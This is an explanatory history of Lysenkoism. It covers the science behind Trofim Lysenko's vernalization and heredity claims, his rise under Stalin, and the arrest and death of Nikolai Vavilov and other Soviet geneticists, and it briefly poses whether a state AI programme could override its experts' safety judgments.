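# Lysenkoism: how Soviet politics overrode scientific judgment, and whether the same could happen to AI safety

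## What was Lysenkoism?

Lysenkoism was both the doctrine of heredity and farming that the agronomist Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976) put forward in the Soviet Union and the state campaign that enforced it. Lysenko held that organisms pass on changes they acquire during life, and that breeders could therefore reshape a crop by changing its growing conditions. By the 1920s, biologists had good evidence for a rival account of heredity, genetics. From the early 1930s, Soviet officials pressed farms to use Lysenko's methods, and in 1948 the state banned genetics. Teaching and research in genetics resumed only after 1964.

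Lysenko called his doctrine Michurinism, after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, who died in 1935. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky write in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019) that Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. That may overstate the difference a little, since Lysenko could quote Michurin against Mendel. But Michurin got his new fruit varieties by crossing distantly related plants, which is ordinary breeding.

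### Genetics by the 1920s

Genetics is the science of how genes, the units of inheritance, pass traits from parents to offspring. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel crossed peas and found that a trait can vanish in one generation and return unchanged in the next, as if parents passed on separate units that never blend. In the 1910s, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students in New York used fruit flies to show that these units lie on chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus. Offspring receive half their chromosomes from each parent. Genes occasionally change by accident, regardless of what the organism needs. Most of these changes, called mutations, do no good, but selection, by nature or by a breeder, keeps the few that help, and they become common over generations.

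According to genetics, surviving a hard winter does not make a wheat plant's seed hardier. If its seed is hardier, the plant had hardier genes to begin with. Geneticists therefore rejected the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the idea that changes an organism undergoes in life pass to its offspring. This idea is often called Lamarckism, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Soviet opponents of genetics called the field "Mendelism-Morganism".

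Soviet researchers were among the leaders of the new science of genetics. Hermann Muller and Calvin Bridges, both from Morgan's circle, came to work in the Soviet Union, and Soviet geneticists went to American and German laboratories. The central figure was Nikolai Vavilov, a plant scientist who had trained with the geneticist William Bateson in England. Vavilov reasoned that a crop would be most varied in the region where farmers first domesticated it, and that breeders should look there for useful genes. He travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds. Marc Somssich's *A Short History of Vernalization* puts the collection at over 250,000 samples and the number of research stations and institutes Vavilov opened at more than 400. Over 2,000 people came to a meeting of the country's geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929. That year Vavilov became president of the new Lenin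 All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL, from its Russian initials).

### What Lysenko claimed, and what was true in it

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family, took a degree in agronomy in 1925 and went to work at one of Vavilov's stations, in Azerbaijan, where he began by studying a real effect. Winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, does not flower properly without a long cold spell. Lysenko soaked winter wheat seed, chilled it for several weeks and sowed it in spring, and it ripened the same summer. He published the work in 1928 and called the treatment *yarovizatsiya*, from the Russian word for spring cereals. In English it is called vernalization.

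Others had used similar techniques before Lysenko. Somssich traces the first documented case to a Colonel Abbott, an American who in 1837–38 sprouted winter wheat in a tub of water, put the seedlings out in the cold and sowed them in April and May. The German botanist Gustav Gassner studied the effect of cold systematically from 1910, using three refrigerators held at different temperatures, and showed in a 1918 book that chilling the soaked seed was enough. The first chapter of *Lysenkoism as a Global Phenomenon* covers a grain-growing technique, similar to Lysenko's, that two Russians, Nikolai and Boris Demchinskii, had devised earlier.

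Temperatures between 0 and 10 °C usually produce the effect, according to *The role of seasonal flowering responses in adaptation of grasses*, and longer cold brings earlier flowering until more cold makes no difference. In wheat and barley, the key gene is *VRN1*, which promotes flowering. *Targets and mechanisms of epigenetic regulation in the temperate cereal vernalisation process* (Daneels, Martinez-Barrales and colleagues, 2025) describes how cold switches it on. Before winter, chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around keep *VRN1* nearly silent. Prolonged cold removes some of these tags and adds others, the gene switches on, and it stays on when the weather warms. Which tags hold it on is still unsettled. Spring varieties often carry a mutation in *VRN1* that lets the gene work without any cold. Plants pass this mutation to their offspring, but chilling affects only the plant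 that was chilled.

**Lysenko claimed that vernalization raises yields.** The biology gives no reason to expect this, and those who had studied the effect before him had seen no gain. Winter varieties outyield spring ones because, as Daneels and colleagues explain, they spend longer growing before they reproduce. A winter wheat chilled in a shed and sown in April would seem to lose much of that advantage. The technique could help where winter would have killed the crop, so several Soviet experts in 1929 thought it promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it, but it went to farms without them.

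Lysenko claimed that the effect of treating winter wheat could be inherited, turning it permanently into spring wheat, and that the reverse change was possible too. In *Soviet Biology*, the English text of his address to VASKhNIL in the summer of 1948, Lysenko (1950) said that a spring cereal could be turned into a winter one in two or three generations. He was wrong, because each generation needs its own winter. The effect of cold passes from cell to cell as a plant grows, but sexual reproduction erases it, according to *Vernalization treatment induces site-specific DNA hypermethylation at the VERNALIZATION-A1 (VRN-A1) locus*, a study of winter bread wheat. Researchers have observed this erasure in thale cress, a small weed often used in laboratories, where cold shuts down a gene that delays flowering. *Resetting FLOWERING LOCUS C Expression After Vernalization Is Just Activation* reports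 that the father's copy of the gene is active again in up to half of newly fertilized eggs, and the mother's copy about three days after pollination.

Lysenko claimed that vernalized winter wheat permanently became spring wheat, which anyone with a field could have tested. In 1953 the Hungarian agriculture ministry told the plant biologist György Rédei to confirm the claim. He could not, and he published that result. According to Somssich, the editor of a Russian journal then altered the translation so that it agreed with Lysenko.

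Some of Lysenko's present-day defenders appeal to epigenetics, the study of heritable changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. Such inheritance occurs in plants. But Lysenko's doctrine required the inherited traits to be adaptive, and there is no evidence that they are, according to *The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context*.

**Lysenko claimed that one species can turn into another.** In his 1948 address, he reported that durum wheat, the hard wheat used for pasta, became bread wheat "by a leap", with no forms in between, when it was sown in autumn for two, three or four years running. The chromosome counts he gave undermine the claim, because durum wheat has 28 chromosomes (four sets of seven) and bread wheat has 42 (six sets of seven).

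To become bread wheat, a durum plant has to gain 14 chromosomes. A dividing cell copies the chromosomes it has, and cold weather does not add new ones. Chromosome numbers do sometimes jump by accident, and the drug colchicine can cause this, as Lysenko knew, but doubling durum's 28 chromosomes gives 56, not the 42 of bread wheat. A more unusual accident that produced 42 would only give the plant extra copies of its own durum chromosomes. Bread wheat's additional 14 came from a different species, a wild goat grass that crossed with a cultivated wheat thousands of years ago.

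Stray grains of bread wheat in the durum seed could explain what Lysenko saw in the field. By his own account durum has no true winter forms, so a hard winter kills nearly all of it. Suppose that one grain in a hundred in the durum sack was bread wheat, that 1% of the durum and half of the bread wheat survived each winter, and that every survivor gave the same amount of seed. Bread wheat would make up about a third of the plants after one winter and 96% after two. These numbers are invented, but stray grains would produce what he reported, a changeover within a few years with no intermediate plants. In his address, he mentions no check on the purity of the seed.

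Many American farmers in the 1840s had similarly believed that wheat could turn into chess, a weedy grass. Benjamin Hodge, a nurseryman in New York State, offered $100 for proof. A claimant produced chess stalks that appeared to grow out of wheat grains, but under a microscope the stalks turned out to be growing through or alongside the rotting grains.

Lysenko claimed in 1948 that members of the same species help one another and that struggle occurs only between different species. He applied this idea to sowing grasses and planting trees on the steppe, and he advised foresters to plant seedlings in dense clusters so that they would support one another. But two oak seedlings side by side compete for the same light, water and minerals, and gardeners thin their rows to reduce this kind of competition. Without competition within a species, Darwin's theory loses much of its force, since natural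 selection works on differences in survival among members of the same species. Lysenko still claimed Darwin's authority, and he blamed the idea of such competition on the bad influence of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows faster than the food supply.

Lysenko claimed that grafting changes heredity. To graft is to set a shoot of one plant, the scion, into the rooted stem of another, the stock. The two do affect each other. In the 1930s the Soviet botanist Mikhail Chailakhyan got a grafted stem to flower under day lengths that suited the stock, and inferred that a substance travels up from the leaves. Lysenko went much further and said that the seeds of grafted plants mix the heredity of both plants, though he agreed that no chromosomes cross the join.

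He brought tomatoes to the 1948 meeting to prove it. The stock had leaves like a potato's and red fruit, while the scion had ordinary feathered leaves and yellowish fruit. Most seeds from the stock grew into plants like the stock, but six plants had feathered leaves, and some of these bore yellow fruit. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii had suspected stray pollen. Lysenko answered that a cross between the two varieties always gives red fruit in the first generation, so pollen could not explain the yellow. This was a fair reply to Zhukovskii, but the scion variety also has feathered leaves and yellow fruit, so a few misplaced seeds would explain those plants. Lysenko described no ungrafted plants grown alongside for comparison.

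All five claims rested on one theory. Lysenko held that every particle of the living body has heredity, that heredity consists in the conditions a body needs to live, and that absorbing new conditions, as a body absorbs food, changes it. Some geneticists wrote as if reproductive cells owed nothing to the parent's body, and Lysenko reasonably objected that in plants these cells grow out of it. But it does not follow that the body's experiences change the heredity those cells carry. He also objected to chance, which geneticists considered central to both mutation and the shuffling of chromosomes. "Science is the enemy of chance," he told the 1948 meeting, and he mocked his opponents for resorting to statistics, which agronomists use to distinguish a better method from a field that happened to do well.

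### The Soviet setting

The Communist Party was the Soviet Union's only legal party and controlled the government and the press. At the end of the 1920s its leader, Joseph Stalin, forced the peasants into collective farms. Agriculture fell into crisis, and officials wanted quick remedies. The state paid for all science, so a biologist who lost its favour had no other employer. Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, counts five scientific disputes, in fields from philosophy to physiology, that the party settled between 1947 and 1951, and notes that the experts could not know beforehand which side it would choose.

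Two official ideas shaped such disputes. The first was "bourgeois science", the charge that a theory was false because it served the capitalist class. *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (Soyfer, 2001) recounts that by 1934 Lysenko was calling genetics hostile to supporters of communism. The second was the practice criterion, the principle that practical usefulness proves a theory. Officials who picked scientists to run institutes also faced what political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able subordinates and loyal ones.

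The dates below come from Borinskaya and colleagues for the years up to 1948, and mostly from Somssich after that.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Lysenko publishes his work on chilling seed. |
| 1929 | Vavilov becomes president of VASKhNIL. |
| 1931 | The government orders farms to adopt vernalization at once. |
| 1932–33 | Famine kills about six million people. |
| 1935 | Vavilov loses the presidency; Lysenko adopts Michurin's name for his doctrine. |
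| 1938 | Lysenko becomes president of VASKhNIL. |
| 1940 | Police arrest Vavilov, who dies in prison in January 1943. |
| 1948 | A VASKhNIL session, with Stalin's approval, condemns genetics, and the ban follows. |
| 1953 | Stalin dies; Nikita Khrushchev, his successor, also backs Lysenko. |
| 1956 | Lysenko resigns as president of VASKhNIL, a post he holds again in 1961–62. |
| 1964 | Khrushchev falls from power. |
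| 1965 | Lysenko loses his post for good. |

The Soviet state overruled its geneticists for political reasons. Could a government running a state-directed AI programme do the same to its own experts' safety judgments, and how much can we learn about that from a case about wheat and heredity? A state-directed AI programme is AI development in which a government sets the goals, chooses the staff or decides on release. A safety judgment is an expert finding on whether a system is safe enough to build, run or release.

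## How did Lysenko win over the Soviet leadership?

Lysenko first came to public notice for a crop of peas. His task at the Azerbaijan station was to find legumes that farmers could sow for the winter, so that livestock would have feed in early spring. According to the online magazine Huxley, the winter of 1925–26 was mild and his peas survived. In 1927 Vitaly Fyodorovich, a reporter for the party newspaper *Pravda*, visited him and wrote an article called "The Winter Fields".

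Fyodorovich's portrait of Lysenko was odd. Part of it appears in English on a popular history site, The Ancient and Esoteric Order of the Jackalope. Fyodorovich wrote that Lysenko gave one "the feeling of a toothache", spoke little and smiled only once, when someone mentioned cherry dumplings. But he also called Lysenko a "barefoot scientist" and credited him with solving the problem of enriching the soil without fertilizer. One mild winter could not show whether the peas would survive a hard one, and the crop failed in later years, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Trofim Lysenko*. By then Lysenko had moved on to wheat.

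### Ukrainian patrons and a warning

The work on legumes led Lysenko to study how temperature affects plant development, which led him to vernalization. Aleksandr Shlikhter, Ukraine's commissar (minister) for agriculture, took up Lysenko's claim that vernalization raised yields and promoted the technique as a miracle.

In a chapter introduced by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017) in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, Lukas Joos disputes the many accounts that give newspapers a large part in Lysenko's success. He argues that the press was repeating the views of officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, who had their own motives for favouring Lysenko. The *Pravda* profile is hard to reconcile with this argument, since it came out before vernalization and concerned a station in Azerbaijan. But a profile could not give Lysenko a post. In the autumn of 1929 he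 took charge of a vernalization laboratory at a new institute of genetics and breeding in Odessa, in Ukraine. A young agronomist from a peasant family had a good chance of promotion then, because the state was opening agricultural institutes faster than it could find qualified staff, and a show trial of engineers in 1928 had begun a campaign against specialists trained before the revolution.

The breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov first published their advice to test this promising technique in an agricultural newspaper on 11 November 1929. Borinskaya and colleagues suggest that they wrote with the authorities' demands in mind, so they may have privately thought the technique less promising than they said.

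A proper test would have compared treated and untreated seed on several soils for several years, because one season's weather can make either look better. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt vernalization at once, which left time for only one or two harvests after the experts' advice. The area sown with vernalized seed then grew quickly.

### The contest in promises

Speed mattered because of the farm crisis that followed collectivization. The state was seizing grain, droughts and crop failures made the shortages worse, and hunger was spreading well before the famine of 1932–33.

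In August 1931 *Pravda* printed a party and government resolution on plant breeding. According to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), it required high-yielding varieties to replace low-yielding ones throughout the country within two years, and gave breeders four or five years to produce new varieties instead of the usual ten to twelve. Breeders had to find high-yielding, protein-rich wheats that resisted cold, drought and disease and could replace rye in the north and east.

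Breeding a new wheat variety usually took ten to twelve years. A breeder wants plants that breed true, but the first generation of a cross carries two different versions of every gene in which its parents differed. Wheat pollinates itself, and each generation of self-pollination halves the share of those genes that are still mixed, to a half in the second generation, a quarter in the third and about 3% in the sixth. The plants are not uniform enough to count as a variety until then. The breeder still has to compare the best lines with existing wheats over several seasons and grow enough seed for farms.

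According to Borinskaya and colleagues, geneticists promised new varieties in four to five years and Lysenko promised them in two to three. The geneticists' figure matches the resolution's deadline, and Medvedev writes that Vavilov and most geneticists considered the resolution's targets unreasonable. So the geneticists had probably cut their own estimate by half or more to meet the state's demand. An official in 1931 could expect a new wheat from Lysenko in 1933 or 1934, from the geneticists in 1935 or 1936, and by ordinary methods in the early 1940s.

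With one generation a year, three years of breeding would leave a quarter of the differing genes still mixed and no time for field trials. Vernalization could have helped a little, since making winter wheat flower without waiting for winter sometimes lets a breeder grow more than one generation a year, but the trials would still have taken years. Lysenko reported success within a few years anyway, but Borinskaya and colleagues call the achievement imaginary. Soyfer writes that vernalization soon failed to raise yields on farms, and that Lysenko then began to falsify results to convince the government of his usefulness.

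Missed deadlines did Lysenko little harm, because he replaced each failed promise with a new one. The geneticists could not compete with this. Many of them worked on fruit flies, and Rispoli notes in *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism* (2014) that they had nothing practical to show in the short term. Genetics later helped farmers, most famously through hybrid maize, but too late for officials who had to answer for the next harvest.

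### Vavilov's help

Vavilov supported Lysenko for several years. In 1932 he spoke warmly of the vernalization work at the International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York. He wanted to use it for breeding. Wheats from different parts of the world flower at different times, and a breeder cannot easily cross plants that do not flower together. Vernalization gave some control over the timing, which would let him use more of the seeds he had collected abroad. But Soviet officials were promoting vernalization as a way to raise the yields of wheat, beans, potatoes and cotton.

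After the famine, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, Yakov Yakovlev, asked Vavilov to "provide full assistance to Lysenko's work". Vavilov did so, and Borinskaya and colleagues believe he acted in good faith. By their dating, he had praised Lysenko's work at Ithaca before Yakovlev made the request, which supports their view.

In 1933 Isaak Prezent, a party member who worked at a state body that assisted scientists, asked leading specialists whether Lysenko deserved one of its prizes. He acknowledged that neither Lysenko nor any research institution had put the work forward. Vavilov, the country's best-known plant scientist, answered that vernalization was without doubt the major achievement of recent decades in plant physiology, and he proposed Lysenko for the prize. In the passages that Rispoli quotes, Vavilov praises the discovery for opening up the world's plants to hybridization and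 makes no claim about yields.

Scientists had rejected an earlier method that resembled Lysenko's, the Demchinskiis' technique for growing grain, which also promised to end Russia's food shortages. Olga Elina, in the volume edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, compares the two cases to show how much scientists did to promote Lysenko's career. Vavilov's letters are strong evidence for her view. If Vavilov had refused to support Lysenko, he might not have stopped him, because the agriculture ministries already backed Lysenko, but he would have deprived them of a respectable scientific endorsement.

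### How Prezent helped turn a technique into a doctrine

Prezent (1902–1969) had joined the party in 1921 and taught the philosophy of biology in Leningrad. He met Lysenko at the geneticists' congress of January 1929. Rispoli repeats a story from a later popular history that Lysenko asked Prezent there who Darwin was and when he could meet him, but it sounds like a joke at Lysenko's expense. Borinskaya and colleagues date the two men's partnership to February 1932, while Rispoli, like deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, dates it to 1934, when Prezent joined Lysenko in Odessa. The later date fits the prize inquiry better, since Prezent wrote during the inquiry as an official about a scientist he wished to advance.

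By this time Prezent had already campaigned against ecology. He attacked it at a zoologists' congress in 1930, where the ecologist Vladimir Stanchinskii brushed him off. In 1933 Prezent and Lysenko investigated the nature reserve that Stanchinskii directed, and the police arrested Stanchinskii the following year.

Before the partnership, Lysenko's theory was mainly about plant physiology. He held that plants develop in stages, each of which needs particular temperatures. Much of this was reasonable, and a geneticist could accept it. With Prezent's help he extended it to heredity and evolution, and he cited Michurin's grafting as further evidence. The two men presented the result as "Soviet creative Darwinism", which was useful because the party had already made Darwinism part of its official ideology.

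Historians disagree about whether Prezent or Lysenko had more influence on the other. Prezent had earlier defended genetics and attacked Lamarckism, so some conclude that Lysenko converted him. Others hold Prezent responsible for Lysenko's ignorance of genetics. Rispoli thinks Prezent had the greater influence. Lysenko had shown no interest in philosophy before they met, he admitted several times that Prezent had helped him with theory, and around 1935 he began to use Marxist terms in his speeches on farming. The evidence that Prezent influenced Lysenko's vocabulary is fairly good. It is much harder to establish whether he also changed Lysenko's beliefs about heredity, because the idea that chilling could permanently change a variety of wheat came from Lysenko's own experiments.

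The doctrine made it riskier to disagree with Lysenko. A finding that vernalized wheat yielded no more than untreated wheat was an ordinary result about a farming method. Once Lysenko and Prezent had tied the method to Darwin, Michurin and Marxist philosophy, they could accuse the agronomist who reported that result of opposing all three. The doctrine also let Lysenko make bigger promises. Vernalization applied only to certain crops in certain climates, but if growing conditions could reshape heredity, he could offer a new variety of almost anything.

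### Stalin's approval

Stalin publicly endorsed Lysenko in February 1935, at a Kremlin congress of collective-farm shock workers, the state's name for workers who exceeded their quotas. Lysenko told the delegates that vernalization had opponents among scientists, and that a class enemy was an enemy whether he was a scientist or not. Stalin called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!" By Medvedev's account, Lysenko had caught Stalin's interest with his generous promises at such meetings.

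The approval came as vernalization was failing. A hectare of wheat takes more than 100 kilograms of seed, and farm workers had to wet it, spread it out and keep it cold for weeks without letting it freeze, rot or sprout too far. Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 the method had proved too laborious to be practical, and that it sometimes did harm by reducing germination. Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, who was already using terror against supposed enemies elsewhere.

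Lysenko, who never joined the party, then rose quickly. In 1935 he became a member of VASKhNIL and of the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest body of the state. He became director of the Odessa institute in 1936 and president of VASKhNIL in 1938, and in 1939 he joined the Academy of Sciences and its ruling council.

Stalin's applause brought Lysenko posts and protection, but the leadership did not yet ban genetics in the 1930s. After geneticists and Lysenko's followers debated in public in December 1936, VASKhNIL set aside considerable funds to expand genetics research. After another debate in October 1939, party officials rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative powers against opponents, but endorsed his complaint that genetics was impractical and contrary to Darwin.

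### Branching wheat and the letters of 1947

Lysenko's position weakened after the war. Soviet geneticists asked British and American colleagues to criticize his theories, and the American geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky translated one of Lysenko's books so that foreign biologists could judge it. Soviet biologists and plant breeders sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about his intolerance. In 1945 the Academy of Sciences elected the physicist Sergei Vavilov as its president. Lysenko had replaced Sergei's brother, Nikolai, at the Institute of Genetics.

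Medvedev believes these challenges seriously threatened Lysenko, and deJong-Lambert and Krementsov write that the foreign criticism impressed party officials. Borinskaya and colleagues, however, think he was bound to win. As the Cold War began, geneticists came under suspicion for their links with the West. Another famine had killed about two million people, and Stalin needed both a remedy and someone to blame. The argument that Lysenko was bound to win is much stronger for late 1947 than for 1945, when the Soviet Union was still an ally of Britain and the United States.

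Lysenko's new remedy came from Stalin. In 1946 Stalin received sheaves of branching wheat from Georgia, his native republic. The ear of this wheat divides into several smaller ears and carries far more grain than usual. On 30 December 1946 Stalin called Lysenko to the Kremlin and gave him seed to work with, 200 grams according to Borinskaya and colleagues, or a sack according to Medvedev. More seed followed from Georgia in sacks.

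Branching wheat was ancient, and earlier attempts to grow it on a large scale had failed. It formed its large ears only when farmers sowed it thinly in fertile soil. A field's yield is the number of ears multiplied by the grain in each, so larger ears don't guarantee a larger harvest. If a branching ear holds five times as much grain as an ordinary one but the plants need five times the space, the field yields the same amount as before. Branching wheat also resisted disease poorly, and its flour had too little gluten for bread.

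Lysenko sowed the branched wheat in the spring of 1947 and praised it in newspapers and magazines long before the harvest, mentioning Stalin's personal interest. On 27 October he sent Stalin the results. The wheat had yielded 500 kilograms per hectare on the Odessa institute's plots, half the regional average. Frost had destroyed the whole crop at Omsk, in Siberia. Yields at Lysenko's own station near Moscow ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms per hectare.

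In the same letter he asked for support against the geneticists. He wrote that Western countries had developed genetics for eugenics and racism rather than farming, and he wanted administrative measures in favour of Michurinism in research and teaching.

Stalin answered four days later. He thought Lysenko had chosen the wrong places, since Odessa was too dry for a southern wheat and Moscow had too little sun, and he suggested trying near Kiev or in western Ukraine instead. He promised government support. He also wrote that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one, that the "Weismannists" (followers of August Weismann, the German biologist who had argued against the inheritance of acquired characteristics) did not deserve discussion, and that "the future belongs to Michurin."

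Medvedev considers the advice about regions sensible, and one bad season at three sites would not prove much about a crop. But Stalin settled the question of heredity in a letter about a harvest that had mostly failed. He had the figures, and Lysenko had not deceived him about that harvest. Stalin had chosen the wheat himself and already believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics. Medvedev considers this belief the main reason for Lysenko's immunity. On 25 November Stalin sent copies of the report to the Politburo, the party's top committee, and told the members that they would discuss it.

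Lysenko exploited Stalin's reply to claim falsely that the two were close, though they met only on official occasions. He also made larger promises. Borinskaya and colleagues write that he promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare, at a time when common wheat yielded 700 to 800, or 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. The promise was five times the best figure Lysenko had reported from his own plots. Medvedev gives a lower promise, 10,000 kilograms per hectare in 1948, with 100,000 hectares under the crop by 1951. Even that is about 13 times the normal yield.

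Lysenko had said he would overcome the plant's defects by "retraining" it in two or three years, as quickly as he had promised new varieties in the early 1930s. In August 1948 he took delegates from the VASKhNIL session to see the wheat at his station outside Moscow. Farms sowed more of it that year. Newspapers had celebrated the wheat before its first harvest but printed no reports of the second. According to Medvedev, the attempt to bring branching wheat into Soviet farming failed completely, and Lysenko kept neither promise. A sculpture of Stalin and Lysenko, with an ear of branching wheat in Stalin's hand, nevertheless stood in the southern city of Stavropol from 1952 to 1961.

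## How were his scientific opponents silenced?

The Soviet state silenced Lysenko's critics in two phases. Between 1936 and 1941 the police arrested many biologists and killed some of them, but genetics stayed legal and universities kept teaching it. In 1948 the party banned genetics, and ministries enforced the ban mainly by dismissing people. Lysenko's responsibility for the 1948 measures is clear because he had asked Stalin for them, but his part in the earlier arrests is harder to establish.

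### The Great Purge

In the Great Purge of 1936 to 1938, Stalin's political police, the NKVD, shot hundreds of thousands of people, most of them on invented charges. By the count of Borinskaya and colleagues, the NKVD shot 12 of VASKhNIL's 52 academicians (full members). Many other geneticists and agronomists died, but nobody has exact numbers.

The purge also killed party officials, army officers and engineers, so a biologist's execution does not by itself show that Lysenko was involved. The police arrested some geneticists before he had any power. Zakharov (2000) gives short biographies of the victims in *Николай Иванович Вавилов и страницы истории советской генетики*, a Russian collection on Vavilov and Soviet genetics. In 1932 the police arrested Lev Ferri, who had helped estimate the size of a gene in fruit flies, and the next year they exiled him to Siberia. In 1933 they arrested Vasilii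 Slepkov, a party member who had set out to prove the inheritance of acquired characteristics but changed his mind after working in a genetics laboratory. In 1936 he lost the job he held in exile, and the police then arrested him again and shot him.

Party officials had also begun to attack Vavilov early. Kolchinsky and Shalimov, in *«Шестой континент» Н. И. Вавилова*, use party documents from Leningrad to date the first attacks to 1929–32. By 1932 Vavilov could no longer choose his staff freely and had lost much of his control over the institutions he headed. His accusers were already saying that his research was misdirected and remote from practice, that his theories were alien to Marxism and that he was devoted to bourgeois science. Lysenko was only beginning his rise then, and officials had already heard these accusations by the time he made them himself.

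In April 1937, at a meeting of VASKhNIL's governing body, Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders gave his work poor support. Soon afterwards the NKVD shot its president, A. I. Muralov, and both his deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and Georgii Meister. Meister, a wheat breeder from Saratov who held the Order of Lenin, had defended genetics in the debate of December 1936 and had asked both sides to keep to scientific arguments. He ran the academy for part of 1937, until his own arrest. Only the timing suggests that Lysenko's complaint led to the arrests, and heads of Soviet institutions were in great danger that year whether or not a colleague had complained. The arrests left the presidency vacant, and Lysenko filled it in 1938.

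The charges rarely had anything to do with science. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, writes that the usual one was "affiliation with an enemy of the people". Working with someone the police had already arrested could be enough, so one arrest in a laboratory led to others. In Tomsk the NKVD arrested the plant geneticist Vladimir Chekhov in 1937, along with a group of his staff, and shot him. The microbiologist Georgii Nadson had used radiation to produce mutations in moulds in 1925, two years before Muller did in fruit flies. The NKVD arrested him in 1937 and shot him in April 1939.

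The government also cut geneticists off from their colleagues abroad. The Seventh International Congress of Genetics was due to meet in Moscow in 1937. The Politburo cancelled it at the end of 1936 and changed its mind a few months later, but the international committee then rescheduled it for 1939 in Edinburgh and chose Vavilov as president. About fifty Soviet geneticists received invitations, but the government let none of them go, and Francis Crew presided in Vavilov's place. Krementsov thinks the break in contact happened because the government was cutting foreign ties in all fields, not because of the quarrel with Lysenko, which Western geneticists generally blamed.

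### Nikolai Vavilov's arrest and death

By 1939 Vavilov was Lysenko's best-known opponent and also his subordinate, since he had stayed on at VASKhNIL as a vice-president. Lysenko had already publicly accused Vavilov and the plant geneticist Georgii Karpechenko of obstructing his methods. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko sent an official complaint about Vavilov to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government. They called Vavilov's public statements anti-Soviet and wrote that he and other geneticists were trying to make it seem that the country persecuted science.

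This complaint is the best evidence against Lysenko. Anti-Soviet speech was a matter for the police, who had shot his two immediate predecessors at the head of VASKhNIL, so he must have known what such a letter could lead to. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that it prompted Vavilov's arrest. A popular article, Military Review's *The flourishing of "proletarian science"*, quotes the opening of a letter of 16 July 1939 from Lavrentii Beria, the head of the NKVD, to Molotov about the period since Lysenko's appointment as president. If the quotation is accurate, the police were interested in the quarrel within weeks of the complaint.

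However, more than a year passed before the arrest. Vavilov was still able to argue with Lysenko at the public debate of October 1939, which ended in a partial rebuke for Lysenko. Lysenko had also not won control of Vavilov's institute. Saito (2013), in *The Institute of Genetics from 1939 to 1940*, finds that around April 1940 geneticists still had more influence than Lysenko's followers at the institute, and that they resisted his attempts to establish a base there. It seems most likely that the complaint helped to build a case against Vavilov, and that someone above Lysenko decided when to use it. The arrest gave Lysenko the control of the institute that he had not gained in two years as president, because he then became its director.

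The NKVD arrested Vavilov on 6 August 1940, while he was on an expedition in western Ukraine. His son Yuri, then a schoolboy, later published documents from the case. In *В долгом поиске* (2008), Yuri recalls that officers searched the family's flat in Leningrad the next day and took many items.

After months of interrogation, the Military Collegium of the Supreme Court tried Vavilov on 9 July 1941, less than three weeks after Germany invaded. His four co-defendants were his close friend Leonid Govorov, Karpechenko, the plant breeder Boris Panshin and A. K. Zaporozhets, who directed an institute for fertilizers and soil science. The charges were sabotage, spying and membership of an anti-Soviet organization, none of which concerned heredity, and the court sentenced all five to death.

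All five asked for clemency. Zakharov reprints the minutes of 26 July 1941, when the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, formally the country's highest authority, considered the requests. Nine members voted, five in person, including Stalin, and four by telephone. Two days later the NKVD shot four of the men. The authorities put off Vavilov's execution and kept him in a cell for condemned prisoners. In October 1941 they moved him to a prison in Saratov, where he had been a professor twenty years earlier. They commuted his sentence to 20 years' imprisonment on 23 June 1942, according to the Iofe Center's *Vavilov Nikolay Ivanovich*. He died of starvation on 26 January 1943, aged 55.

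The minutes are firm evidence that Stalin was personally involved in Nikolai Vavilov's sentence. No one has evidence that firm of Lysenko's involvement. The state cleared Vavilov's name in 1955, but Yuri Vavilov writes that it banned publication of the facts about Nikolai's last years until the autumn of 1987. The 1972 volume of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia mentioned only that his scientific work had stopped in 1940.

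Vavilov had also directed the Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad, which held his seed collection. His successor there, Iohann Eichfeld, a former student who had become a supporter of Lysenko, dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. Borinskaya and colleagues count at least 10 leading researchers from the institute who were shot or died in prison, 12 who spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 who lost their jobs, and they call the list far from complete. One of the dead was Konstantin Fliaksberger, the country's leading specialist on wheat and the first person to translate Mendel's paper on peas into Russian. He died of exhaustion in prison in 1942 while awaiting trial.

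For comparison, the same paper cites a count for all of Nazi Germany of 2 biologists arrested and murdered and 39 dismissed for political or racial reasons. The Soviet total of 48 is fairly close to the German total of 41, but one Soviet institute lost at least five times as many people to execution and prison as the count gives for all of Germany.

The German invasion interrupted the persecution in 1941. By then Lysenko's followers had taken over almost all the genetics research institutions, but Krementsov notes that geneticists kept their posts in the universities and in a few laboratories of the Academy of Sciences. After the war, they used these posts to train students and publish criticism of Lysenko.

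### The session of August 1948

Lysenko's critics were gaining ground in the months before the ban. In November 1947 and February 1948, leading specialists from several branches of biology criticized his views at conferences at Moscow State University. Even Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the science section of the party's propaganda department, spoke against him. In April 1948 Lysenko wrote to Stalin that such accusations were making it hard for him to work.

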